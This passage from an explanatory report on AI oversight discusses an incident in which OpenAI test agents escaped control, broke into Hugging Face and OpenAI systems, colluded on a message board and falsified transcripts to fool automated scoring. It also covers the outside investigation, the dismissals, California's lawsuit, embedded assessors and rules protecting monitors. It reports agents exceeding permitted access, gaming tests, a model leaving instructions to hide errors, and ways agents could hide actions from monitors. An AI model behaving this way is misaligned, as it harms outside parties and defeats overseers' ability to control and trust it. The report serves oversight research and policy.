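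The most severe alarms now call staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This reverses the default on 27 June, when staff needed a reason to stop the test.

OpenAI also plans to have AI models read the reasoning of every agent with access to tools. It says its present monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their actions. But OpenAI already knew what to look for when it made this claim, and its technical report gives no figure for how many harmless research runs the monitor would flag. The claim also doesn't cover how people would have responded to the alert. In June, people received an alert two weeks before the break-in and decided to let the test continue, so the 30-minute rule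 may matter more than the better monitor.

### Who noticed first

The attack on Hugging Face's production systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. According to the public broadcaster KQED, Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests.

On 19 July, OpenAI's cyber-security tool detected the agents' second intrusion, which was into OpenAI's own infrastructure. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials and had come across the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. OpenAI made its involvement public the next day (OpenAI, 2026).

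Hugging Face would therefore probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually. But OpenAI's account contains no sign that any of its monitors recognised the attack while it was happening. If the agents had left OpenAI's infrastructure alone after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face.

Hugging Face had two advantages as a monitor, since it had no test results to protect and no reason to mistake the intrusion for part of a test. A smaller target with no security staff might not have noticed the intrusion.

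### Six days on site

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine how the agents had behaved. It agreed terms with them on 29 July and announced the investigation the same day. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt published the results on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control.

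The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, but the company invited them back twice, for a total of six days. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it estimated was worth roughly $400,000. The investigators received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning intact, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

The investigators got considerably better evidence on their return visits. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received a much wider set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. They then drew 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.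 Few of the monitors described so far have checked their coverage this way.

About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They were mostly trying to cheat on the test. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as instructed, and they were looking for files on Hugging Face that might show how the test was scored.

The agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but more than 90% of the 533 then active on the board quickly took part. A copy of the investigation on the forum LessWrong, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, describes one agent that called the activity malicious and declined to join.

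This bears on the earlier argument that automation removes colleagues who might refuse or report. About 95% of the attackers were copies of one model, which was trained to persist at difficult tasks and to collaborate. They also read one another's messages. Hundreds of such agents offer little more protection than a few, because whatever persuades one to join an attack will probably persuade most of the others.

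### What the investigators could not judge

The investigation did not evaluate OpenAI's monitoring. Its agreed scope excluded whether the safeguards were effective, how far the security breach extended, and whether OpenAI's own inquiry and repairs were sound. It also excluded what the agents had done during training and the later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. For the alarms in the table, the public therefore relies almost entirely on OpenAI's account, which Wijk and colleagues did not see before publication and did not try to confirm.

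OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators' private version contained more than 100 quotations from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public one. The investigators say the company removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

METR's work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and its investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident. They say this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing, though they stand by their conclusions. OpenAI paid METR no fee that it could withdraw, but METR could still lose access, and investigators can be aware of that risk even if the company never threatens it.

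The three investigators had six days, so each would have had to read about 72 transcripts a day, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators checked what they could, but much of the material was hard to follow, and they didn't notice some of the model's errors for a while.

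GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that had attacked Hugging Face, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no specific instance of GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but could not rule it out. Switching to another developer's model would have meant sending OpenAI's confidential transcripts to a competitor.

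METR does not claim that a visit of this kind is enough. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full inquiry could take weeks or months and would also cover how training produced the behaviour and whether the repairs would work. A commenter on the LessWrong copy blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have, to be required by law if companies don't offer them. The objection to the terms is fair, but it is a weaker objection to the findings, since OpenAI widened the investigators' access when they pointed out gaps, and the findings are unflattering to the company.

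### Three dismissals

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were lead authors on the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, and Korbak had been outspoken inside OpenAI's research community about how hard the company's new Astra model was to monitor. A commentator quoted in the newsletter thezvi says all three were central to the METR and Redwood investigation.

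In its first statement, OpenAI did not name them but said that three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The *Wall Street Journal*, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that they had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the misconduct went beyond that, and denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. According to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, the company said on 9 October that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

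In a letter to OpenAI's leaders, which they made public on 8 October, the researchers disputed the company's description of events. They believe that it fired them for their safety advocacy. Korbak says the company told him the reason was the way he had communicated with METR, but he regards that communication as part of his job.

Neither account is complete. OpenAI has not said publicly what the information was, who received it or what else the researchers did to break its trust. It may have good legal reasons for this, as thezvi allows, but outsiders cannot tell whether this was a serious leak or a technical breach of the rules. It is also unclear from Korbak's account whether he had permission to share whatever he shared, because talking to METR can be part of someone's job while some documents remain off limits.

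The two sides also disagree about how clear the rules are. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while the letter asks the company to set out how staff may work with outside safety organisations, so that nobody has to guess where the "shifting lines" are. OpenAI could help resolve this by publishing the guidance that applied before the dismissals, which would reveal nothing private about the three researchers.

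The timing is consistent with retaliation. The dismissals came about five weeks after the METR and Redwood report, and all three researchers had recently criticised the industry or OpenAI in public. Balesni had put the chance that AI kills everyone at more than 10%. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI does, and very happy that he was allowed to say so.

But the timing also fits ordinary enforcement. People who work with outside assessors have far more chances than their colleagues to break a rule about sharing information, so a company that applied such a rule fairly would still mostly catch people like these. Public criticism alone is a poor explanation, because plenty of others had been just as critical. Wang counted 1,386 people who had signed a petition asking the American government to slow AI development, and estimated that they made up 8–10% of staff at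 the leading developers.

The dismissals probably make it riskier for OpenAI's remaining staff to speak to outsiders, even if the company acted properly. An employee who doesn't know what the three did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it, so the safest course is to tell outside assessors less. This especially affects embedded assessors, who depend on employees to explain what they are looking at.

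The letter asked OpenAI to keep its September commitment to place outside safety auditors inside the company. It also asked OpenAI to preserve people's ability to monitor its models and to support open discussion between its researchers and others in the field. A research leader told OpenAI's staff that the company "strongly agreed". As thezvi points out, OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it, so clear rules for talking to outsiders would be better evidence.

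### California's complaint

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the safeguards and monitoring needed to protect the public. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies and misled people by claiming it tested these models under strict control and constant oversight.

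Much of this rests on events that OpenAI has acknowledged. The complaint says that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and the company concedes in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The two sides mainly disagree about what this means. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI has called the attack a "warning shot", which presents it as the first sign of a new danger, while Bonta calls it foreseeable. The alarm of 27 June favours Bonta on this point, since responders had by then traced the trouble to this same test.

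It is harder to establish that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI knew that its models could hack and that it had turned safeguards off. It is less clear what it knew about the escape, because that knowledge was spread among a team in May, responders in June and leaders in July. The leaders say the message board's existence and significance were not apparent to them. Internal messages from those weeks would help show whether anyone senior understood the risk and went ahead anyway.

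The complaint and the technical report also differ on how OpenAI found out. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it, days later. According to OpenAI's report, its own tool raised the alarm on 19 July, and OpenAI then told Hugging Face. The accounts partly overlap, because OpenAI relied on Hugging Face's announcement and records to make the connection, but the complaint omits the alarm.

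OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of AI agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to judge without knowing what OpenAI counts as a loss of control and how many tests it ran. The July runs of ExploitGym alone launched tens of thousands of agents. A company that monitors its agents more closely will also find more cases, so a rival with a lower count may just have worse monitoring.

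California says OpenAI withheld the useful details and answered the state's subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office. If the case goes ahead, a court could order the company to produce more. The Robodebt royal commission also had that power, but METR and Redwood did not.

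OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI developer has identified. He also cited the detailed reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic and Meta have both disclosed that their models hacked real systems during tests, which supports his point about other companies. This may be a good argument for industry-wide rules, but it does not address the complaint about how OpenAI handled its own alarms.

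The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, so the order to change practices would matter much more. A court might count violations very differently. The state's claims were untested allegations when it filed the suit.

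### Weak, attacked or understaffed?

Strong evidence shows that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate in July. Most of it comes from the company, which had little reason to exaggerate its failures. AI monitors were not reading the reasoning that would have exposed the agents, and staff did not stop the test when another monitor caught the agents. Unlike in the TD Bank case, nothing published so far shows that anyone at OpenAI wanted weak monitoring.

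The agents also interfered with monitoring. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications by agents, meant to deceive the test's automated scoring. These falsifications did not cause the missed warnings, because the alarms of 27 June and 5 July reached people. In the days before the attack on Hugging Face, most of the activity on the message board was about ways to deceive the scoring, and the attack grew out of that effort. The agents therefore targeted a monitor first, but they did so to pass a test, and the investigators found no sign of a plan to take control of OpenAI.

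According to the Associated Press, the complaint says OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. "Were able to" could mean that they did so in ordinary work, or only that they could have. If they did, that would be much stronger evidence that AI agents attack their monitors than the July falsifications were.

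OpenAI removed three people who worked on monitoring, but there is no proof that it did so because of that work. They were researchers, not the staff who answered alarms, and OpenAI dismissed them more than two months after the attack, so the dismissals can't explain what went wrong in July. The dismissals could still affect what happens next, because OpenAI has lost two researchers who had warned about the problem it now faces with Astra.

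## Should AI developers be audited by their own staff or by outsiders placed inside?

In July 2026 OpenAI had working alarms, but nobody had made sure that the people who received them would stop a test. Auditors look for such gaps before they cause harm. An AI developer can employ its own auditors, or it can admit embedded assessors, who work inside the company but for someone else. Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to admit embedded assessors, and each had chosen its first ones by the end of November.

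### An audit office of the developer's own

According to Gomez and colleagues, Schuett was among the first to argue, in 2024, that internal audit could cover risks at AI developers that model tests miss. An outside evaluator can ask a model for help with a biological weapon and see whether it refuses, but that test can't show who in the company could steal the model or whether anyone reads the alarms.

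In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking whether AI developers' company-wide safeguards worked or whether the developers followed their own safety policies. Listed companies usually have internal auditors, so a developer owned by one, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind, presumably has auditors somewhere in its corporate group. But an ordinary audit department can spend the whole year on accounts and suppliers without examining how the company monitors its AI agents.

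The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which many developers have signed, requires them to make someone responsible for assessing how they manage the gravest risks, and to report the results to the board. This may encourage developers to set up internal audit units, which would be one way to comply.

Such a unit could audit models, systems or governance. A model audit checks whether tests of a model's dangerous abilities reflect how it really behaves. A system audit checks what surrounds the model, such as access controls, logs and incident response. A governance audit checks who is allowed to make which decisions and whether warnings reach those people. The setting that left Anthropic's biological safeguards off for eleven months was a system fault, and an auditor could have found it by planting a forbidden request in the affected traffic. OpenAI's decision to continue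 its test after the alarm of 27 June was largely a governance fault.

Audits of models give the most direct evidence of danger, but they are the most expensive, can delay a release and go out of date quickly as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of governance are cheap and go out of date slowly, but the auditors may approve procedures that nobody follows. Gomez and colleagues cite Equifax, an American credit agency that had written policies for security incidents but left known weaknesses unrepaired until hackers used them in 2017. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. Most of the known monitoring failures at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 involved systems or governance, so a new audit office could do useful work before it hired anyone able to test a model.

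The auditors could be employees, contractors or a mixture. Employees know the company and can read secret material without taking it off the premises, but outsiders may doubt that they judge their own employer impartially. Contractors can start sooner. The British bank Monzo outsourced all its internal auditing in 2018 and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of audit who hires specialists for particular jobs and can keep the most sensitive material from them. But the specialists then depend on what the head of audit passes on. When METR reviewed an Anthropic report on sabotage by AI models in 2025, for example, it relied mainly on the company's answers to detailed questions and did not inspect most of the evidence behind them.

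Deciding how often to audit is harder at an AI developer than at a bank. Internal auditors usually examine high-risk areas once a year, but leading developers release a major model about every 110 days, so three could come out between audits. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks. If OpenAI had ordered one when staff noticed the agents' message board in late May, it would have finished in July, around the time of the attack on Hugging Face. Continuous auditing, in which software constantly tests safeguards, would be fast enough, but someone would have to check the software.

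Schuett also foresaw friction with release schedules, a shortage of people who understand both auditing and AI, and difficulty keeping auditors independent at young companies run by their founders. The last seems the most serious. If the directors share the chief executive's wish to release a model, they can accept the risk and file away the auditor's report without telling the public.

### What outsiders can find

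For several years, outside evaluators mostly tested models from their own offices shortly before release. OpenAI has supported independent tests of early versions of its models since GPT-4. METR had more access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating developers let METR test their most capable internal models, with the chains of thought intact, and told it how they monitored AI at work. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public details could appear in the public version.

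Apollo Research, an evaluator that studies deception by AI models, argues that testing a finished model isn't enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer didn't intend. It wants outsiders to examine training as well, including earlier versions of the model, the rewards it received and how the developer reacted to warning signs. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it intends to do such work, but at least one good example supports it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users. An evaluator who saw only the finished model might not have learned of this.

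Other risks depend on how a developer uses its models, which is easiest to see from inside. This is the main argument of *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a GovAI paper by Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026). The paper cites METR's three weeks inside Anthropic in March 2026. METR found that changing one setting on a computer made Anthropic's software misclassify an agent's activity, which made the monitor much less likely to check it. METR thought the flaw would be very hard to spot without knowing Anthropic's infrastructure.

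METR and Redwood Research did something similar at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August, separately from their investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that each sent one researcher. The researchers found a trick that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitor. They also found a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to get around its security limits and act with all the permissions of the person using it. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected safeguards in use, but METR and Redwood have not verified this.

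Two people found these flaws in three weeks, which suggests that there were more to find. A good internal audit team might have found them too. The outsiders could tell the public very little, although being able to do so is the usual argument for using them. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood had agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose what it had removed.

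### What evaluators ask for

Charnock and colleagues identify seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle in advance: what to examine, how to gather information, when to come, how long to stay, what legal terms to work under, what to publish and where to take unresolved concerns. They recommend starting with how the developer monitors and restricts its internal AI agents, and whether its models behave as intended. Assessors should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and a developer that refuses a request should explain why.

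They also want assessments to run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive details but not findings that are merely embarrassing. A senior employee would be responsible for the company's response, and serious disagreements would go to the board. If that failed, the assessors would go to the government. This last step would probably strengthen the assessors' position most, since directors would know that a warning they ignored might reach the government.

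The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is an open letter with a similar aim, published on 18 September. More than 100 people signed it, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its conditions are that:

- the company should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make payment depend on the findings;
- each company should admit several evaluators with different expertise;
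- evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, subject only to narrow and time-limited redactions, and to speak directly to the company's board;
- the company should not be able to punish unwelcome findings, whether through lawsuits or by cutting off funding;
- evaluators should have the access of highly privileged employees, including private conversations with relevant staff.

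Some signatories run evaluation organisations, which would gain work and freedom under these terms. Many others have no obvious stake in them, and several of the terms resemble what internal auditors already expect from their employers.

### OpenAI's four agreements

On 12 September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November, the day California sued OpenAI, the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit laboratory that studies how AI models behave) and Goodfire (a company that studies how models work internally). The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the passages from OpenAI's and Apollo's announcements quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), with added details from press reports.

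| Assessor | Task | Time and access | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview and can redact evidence |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run based on rewards; later, test its monitors | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than METR's own proposal; second task not yet final |
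| Transluce | Judge OpenAI's tests of how finished models behave | Six weeks from early December; a handful of models with their reasoning, selected tests, many transcripts | Cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings during training | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some findings |

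Transluce says its access is not "employee-like". According to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*, Apollo believes a truly independent assessment needs employee-level access, but it has accepted less for now. The article gives an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, who thinks outsiders need internal records to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. OpenAI can withhold material from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. It has agreed not to withhold material just because it is unfavourable, but Apollo may find this hard to check without seeing what OpenAI withheld.

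The restrictions on talking to employees have attracted the most criticism. WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale. She says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read Slack, which OpenAI's staff use to message each other. If someone who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

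Suppose ten of a company's thousand employees know about a serious problem, and managers approve fifty people for interviews. If managers choose them without regard to the problem, the list has about a 40% chance of including at least one of the ten, but that chance falls to zero if they choose only people who don't know about it. Assessors can ask OpenAI to add names, but they have to know whom to ask for, and the people who could tell them may be the ones missing from the list. After October's dismissals, even approved employees may hesitate to say anything that a manager might later call confidential.

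OpenAI also bars Apollo from publishing information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo's assessors can still use what they hear to decide where to look, and Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

The ban on publishing Transluce's results about internal-only models is more worrying. Charnock and colleagues describe the models that attacked Hugging Face as internal to OpenAI, and developers tend to use their most capable models inside the company before anyone outside can. Transluce can pass its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so the directors would hear about a dangerous internal model, but the public would not hear about it from Transluce. This arrangement falls well short of the letter's condition on openness.

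Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI has the final say over much of what the assessors examine and has given each of them different terms. The differences are partly reasonable, since an assessor reading test results needs less than one searching a training run. METR has considerable freedom to set its own priorities within its assigned run, but OpenAI chose that run and acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed in October.

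OpenAI's spokeswoman, Gaby Raila, replied that there are currently no standards for embedded evaluations and that the company expects to deepen these relationships over time. No law sets out what an assessor inside an AI company may see, but evaluators had published their minimum conditions two months earlier, and Transluce is already using the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for disclosing an evaluation's terms. A lack of standards is a fair reason to begin with small pilots, but it doesn't explain why Altman promised more than the company then gave.

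In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI is quoted linking the assessments to the White House accord of 29 September, a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six technology companies. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The November agreements plausibly fulfil that promise. Mowshowitz praises the choice of assessors but fears that OpenAI is retreating from Altman's earlier, stronger pledge, because the company mentioned the accord and not the pledge.

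In the summer, OpenAI gave METR and Redwood deep access, including to internal code and documents, but in return the public summary was very thin. In November it let assessors publish more, but seems to have shown them less. The evaluators' letter asks for both deep access and permission to publish more, which OpenAI's agreements haven't yet combined.

Transluce will say publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. The public can't judge the arrangement by its results until Transluce's six weeks end, in mid-January 2027 at the earliest.

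### Accenture at Anthropic

Anthropic announced in September that its first embedded evaluator would be the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Anthropic said evaluators would be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how it builds and uses its models, as an employee could. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025.

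That group appears to break the letter's condition against other significant business. A fixed fee for the assessment doesn't remove the problem, because Accenture could lose the joint business as well as the fee. Accenture's managers would be aware of this even if nobody at Anthropic threatened it. But Accenture is very large and has many other clients, so losing Anthropic might hurt it less than losing an only big customer would hurt a small evaluator.

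Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are unsettled. It is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work, which would bring it closer to meeting the conditions on independence and on admitting several evaluators. There may also be a practical reason to hire a consulting firm. Charnock and colleagues note that few organisations are qualified for this work, and a firm like Accenture can assign staff to it more easily than a small nonprofit can.

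Control over publication has been just as contentious. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, citing people familiar with the talks, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had apparently progressed by 8 October. OpenAI told Reuters that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

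Anthropic says evaluators it has worked with before control their methods, their conclusions and what they publish. It reserves the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models operate and the two sides build a working relationship. Inexperience is a good reason for letting Anthropic comment on a draft, because new assessors will make mistakes. It is a much weaker reason for letting Anthropic approve the report, because the company could then block a correct finding. If this rule applies to Faculty, the evaluator with the closest business ties to Anthropic would also have the least freedom to publish.

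### Who can afford to be independent?

An assessor that refuses payment is less dependent on the developer, but still not financially independent. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and provides equipment and a workplace. Transluce could not do the work without this support. It also hopes for broader access in a second assessment in early 2027, so, like METR, it could lose access.

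Mowshowitz cites a report in *The Information* that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing that much money is some evidence of independence. But Goodfire's main task is to help OpenAI's researchers make improvements, which seems to Mowshowitz much like contract work. This may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is more consulting than auditing, and outsiders should not count it as an independent opinion.

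Evaluators have their own conflict-of-interest rules. Apollo Research, for instance, excludes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. Such a rule covers an employee who owns shares, but not the evaluator's dependence on the developer's cooperation. A central fund could pay AI assessors, as one paid the auditors in the Gujarat experiment, but developers would still control access unless someone could compel them to grant it.

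This dependence might increase if evaluators embedded at one developer were barred from working at another at the same time, an idea Reuters reports the parties have discussed. An evaluator that offends its only client risks all of its work, rather than the quarter it would risk if it had four equal clients. Developers could protect their secrets with less harm by barring individuals instead of whole organisations.

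### Why companies set limits

Developers have good reasons to restrict assessors. Someone who works in their offices may overhear an unreleased idea or learn how engineers solve a problem, and will still know it after the contract ends. Redacting the details of a monitor's flaws protects the monitor as well as the company, because those details could help someone exploit the flaws. Anthropic kept METR's best attack strategy out of its public report because it feared this.

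Other industries manage similar risks without keeping inspectors out. Charnock and colleagues describe European Central Bank inspectors who work in lockable rooms with read-only access to a bank's systems, and senior American bank examiners who must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. OpenAI took comparable precautions in the summer, when an escort accompanied the researchers from METR and Redwood on site and the computers they used never left the building. An escort protects secrets but may also make employees less willing to talk, and it conflicts with the letter's request for private conversations.

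Staff privacy is another reason for caution. Slack messages can include remarks about health, pay or colleagues that staff didn't expect strangers to read. A company could instead open the channels where staff discuss incidents and safety, and let assessors ask for others. That would have let the assessors find out whether the late-May warning reached anyone who could act on it, without opening every private conversation.

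Lawyers, by contrast, worry that an assessor's report could become evidence in a lawsuit. In an earlier case that Charnock and colleagues cite, a federal court ordered the American bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. OpenAI, which is defending itself against a suit by California, could have to hand over an assessor's report in the same way. The public may have little sympathy for this concern, but it affects what a company will agree to voluntarily. A developer that admits assessors takes on a legal risk that a less careful rival avoids by refusing them, which is one of the better arguments for making assessments compulsory.

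### Using one to check the other

Internal auditors can watch a company all year, know whom to ask and see material that it would never show an outsider. TD Bank's auditors, for example, had years to challenge the gaps in its screening. But internal auditors' employer decides what happens to their reports and their careers. Outside assessors have other employers and may speak in public, but they usually get only a few weeks and a list of permitted questions. METR's investigators at first saw only the transcripts that OpenAI had picked.

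Internal auditors and embedded assessors could make up for some of each other's weaknesses. An internal audit team might stage 100 attacks by AI agents every month and record how many reach a human reviewer. An embedded assessor could repeat 20 of them, chosen at random, and publish how often the results differ. This is close to what the technicians did in Gujarat, and the published figures would reveal little about how the monitors work. The assessor would also learn what the internal auditors had examined and could ask about the areas they had left out. If an internal auditor found something serious, someone outside the company would already know where to look for it, so managers would find it harder to hide.

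This works best for things that two people can count in the same way. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is difficult to learn much from test results about a model outside the settings where it was tested. Two auditors with unlimited access might agree on every number and still be wrong about how a new model would behave. They could establish more reliably whether anyone was watching the model and whether that person had the authority to stop it.

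## What protects a monitor from those it monitors?

Laws that punish interference can protect a monitor, as can good design that makes interference hard to hide. The laws mostly determine who may appoint and remove the monitor, what it may see, who pays it and whether it may publish. The table compares the main European and American rules for automated systems as of the beginning of December 2026.

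| Monitor | Appointment and removal | Access | Who pays | Publication | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection officer | The organisation appoints, but may not dismiss the officer for doing the job | Personal data and the operations that use it | The organisation | Must keep secrecy, but cooperates with the regulator | In force since 2018 |
| Compliance head of a very large platform in the EU | The platform appoints; its management body must approve a removal | Direct access to the management body; no list of records | The platform | No right to publish, but cooperates with regulators | In force |
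| Outside auditor of a very large platform in the EU | The platform chooses, within limits on conflicts of interest | All relevant data and premises | The platform | The platform publishes the report and may remove confidential details | In force |
| Outside evaluator under the EU code for general-purpose AI | The developer chooses | Enough to test the model | Usually the developer | The developer publishes a summary where necessary | Voluntary, since 2025 |
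| Safety employee under California's SB 53 | The developer hires, but may not punish a protected report | Whatever the job opens | The developer | May report to certain authorities and managers | In force since January 2026 |
| Verifier or auditor under California's SB 813 and AB 1405 | The developer chooses, if it wants one | By contract | Usually the developer | By contract, subject to state rules still to come | Passed in September 2026; developers need not use one |
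| Outside auditor under the White House accord | The company chooses | By agreement | Usually the company | By agreement | Voluntary, since September 2026 |
| Licensed verifier in California's November proposal | The state licenses, and might assign | The people and information it needs | Developers, through fees | Unredacted findings go to the state | Not law |

In all the binding arrangements, the monitored party still chooses and pays the monitor, as the plants in Gujarat did before the experiment. The law only limits what that party can do to the monitor afterwards.

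### Europe's protected officers

The European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) requires a data protection officer at most public bodies and at companies whose core business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data on a large scale. The officer deals with the regulator and checks how the organisation uses personal data. The organisation must provide the resources and access the officer needs, and may not tell the officer how to do the job or dismiss or penalise them for doing it. A company that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

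An employer can try to get around the ban by giving another reason for the dismissal. In 2018 the German company Leistritz dismissed its data protection officer, who also led its legal team, because it wanted to outsource both jobs. German law is stricter than the EU regulation and lets an employer dismiss such an officer only for a serious cause. The lower courts held that a reorganisation was not one. Germany's Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether EU law allowed such a strict rule. In June 2022 the EU court said it did, as long as the rule did not protect an officer who was no longer qualified or failed to do the work. Two months later the German court confirmed that the dismissal was void.

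Leistritz may well have been telling the truth about its reasons. Ordinary reasons for removing a monitor are so common that a court often can't tell an honest one from a pretext, and under the German rule it doesn't have to. But the rule also means that a company may have to keep an officer whose job it has good grounds to abolish. A single lawsuit doesn't show how many officers accept a settlement and leave quietly.

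The EU's Digital Services Act protects monitors at online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, a copy of the relevant articles, requires the head of compliance to be a senior manager independent of the operating teams. The platform may not remove this person without the approval of its management body. This rule protects the head of compliance from being removed by a product manager, but gives much less protection against a chief executive who dominates the management body.

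Platforms must also assess the risks that their services create at least once a year, and before they launch any feature likely to affect those risks critically, as legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines* shows. An outside firm then audits the platform's compliance every year at the platform's expense. The firm may not take a fee that depends on the result or audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. (Gujarat allowed three, and its auditors still reported what the plants wanted.)

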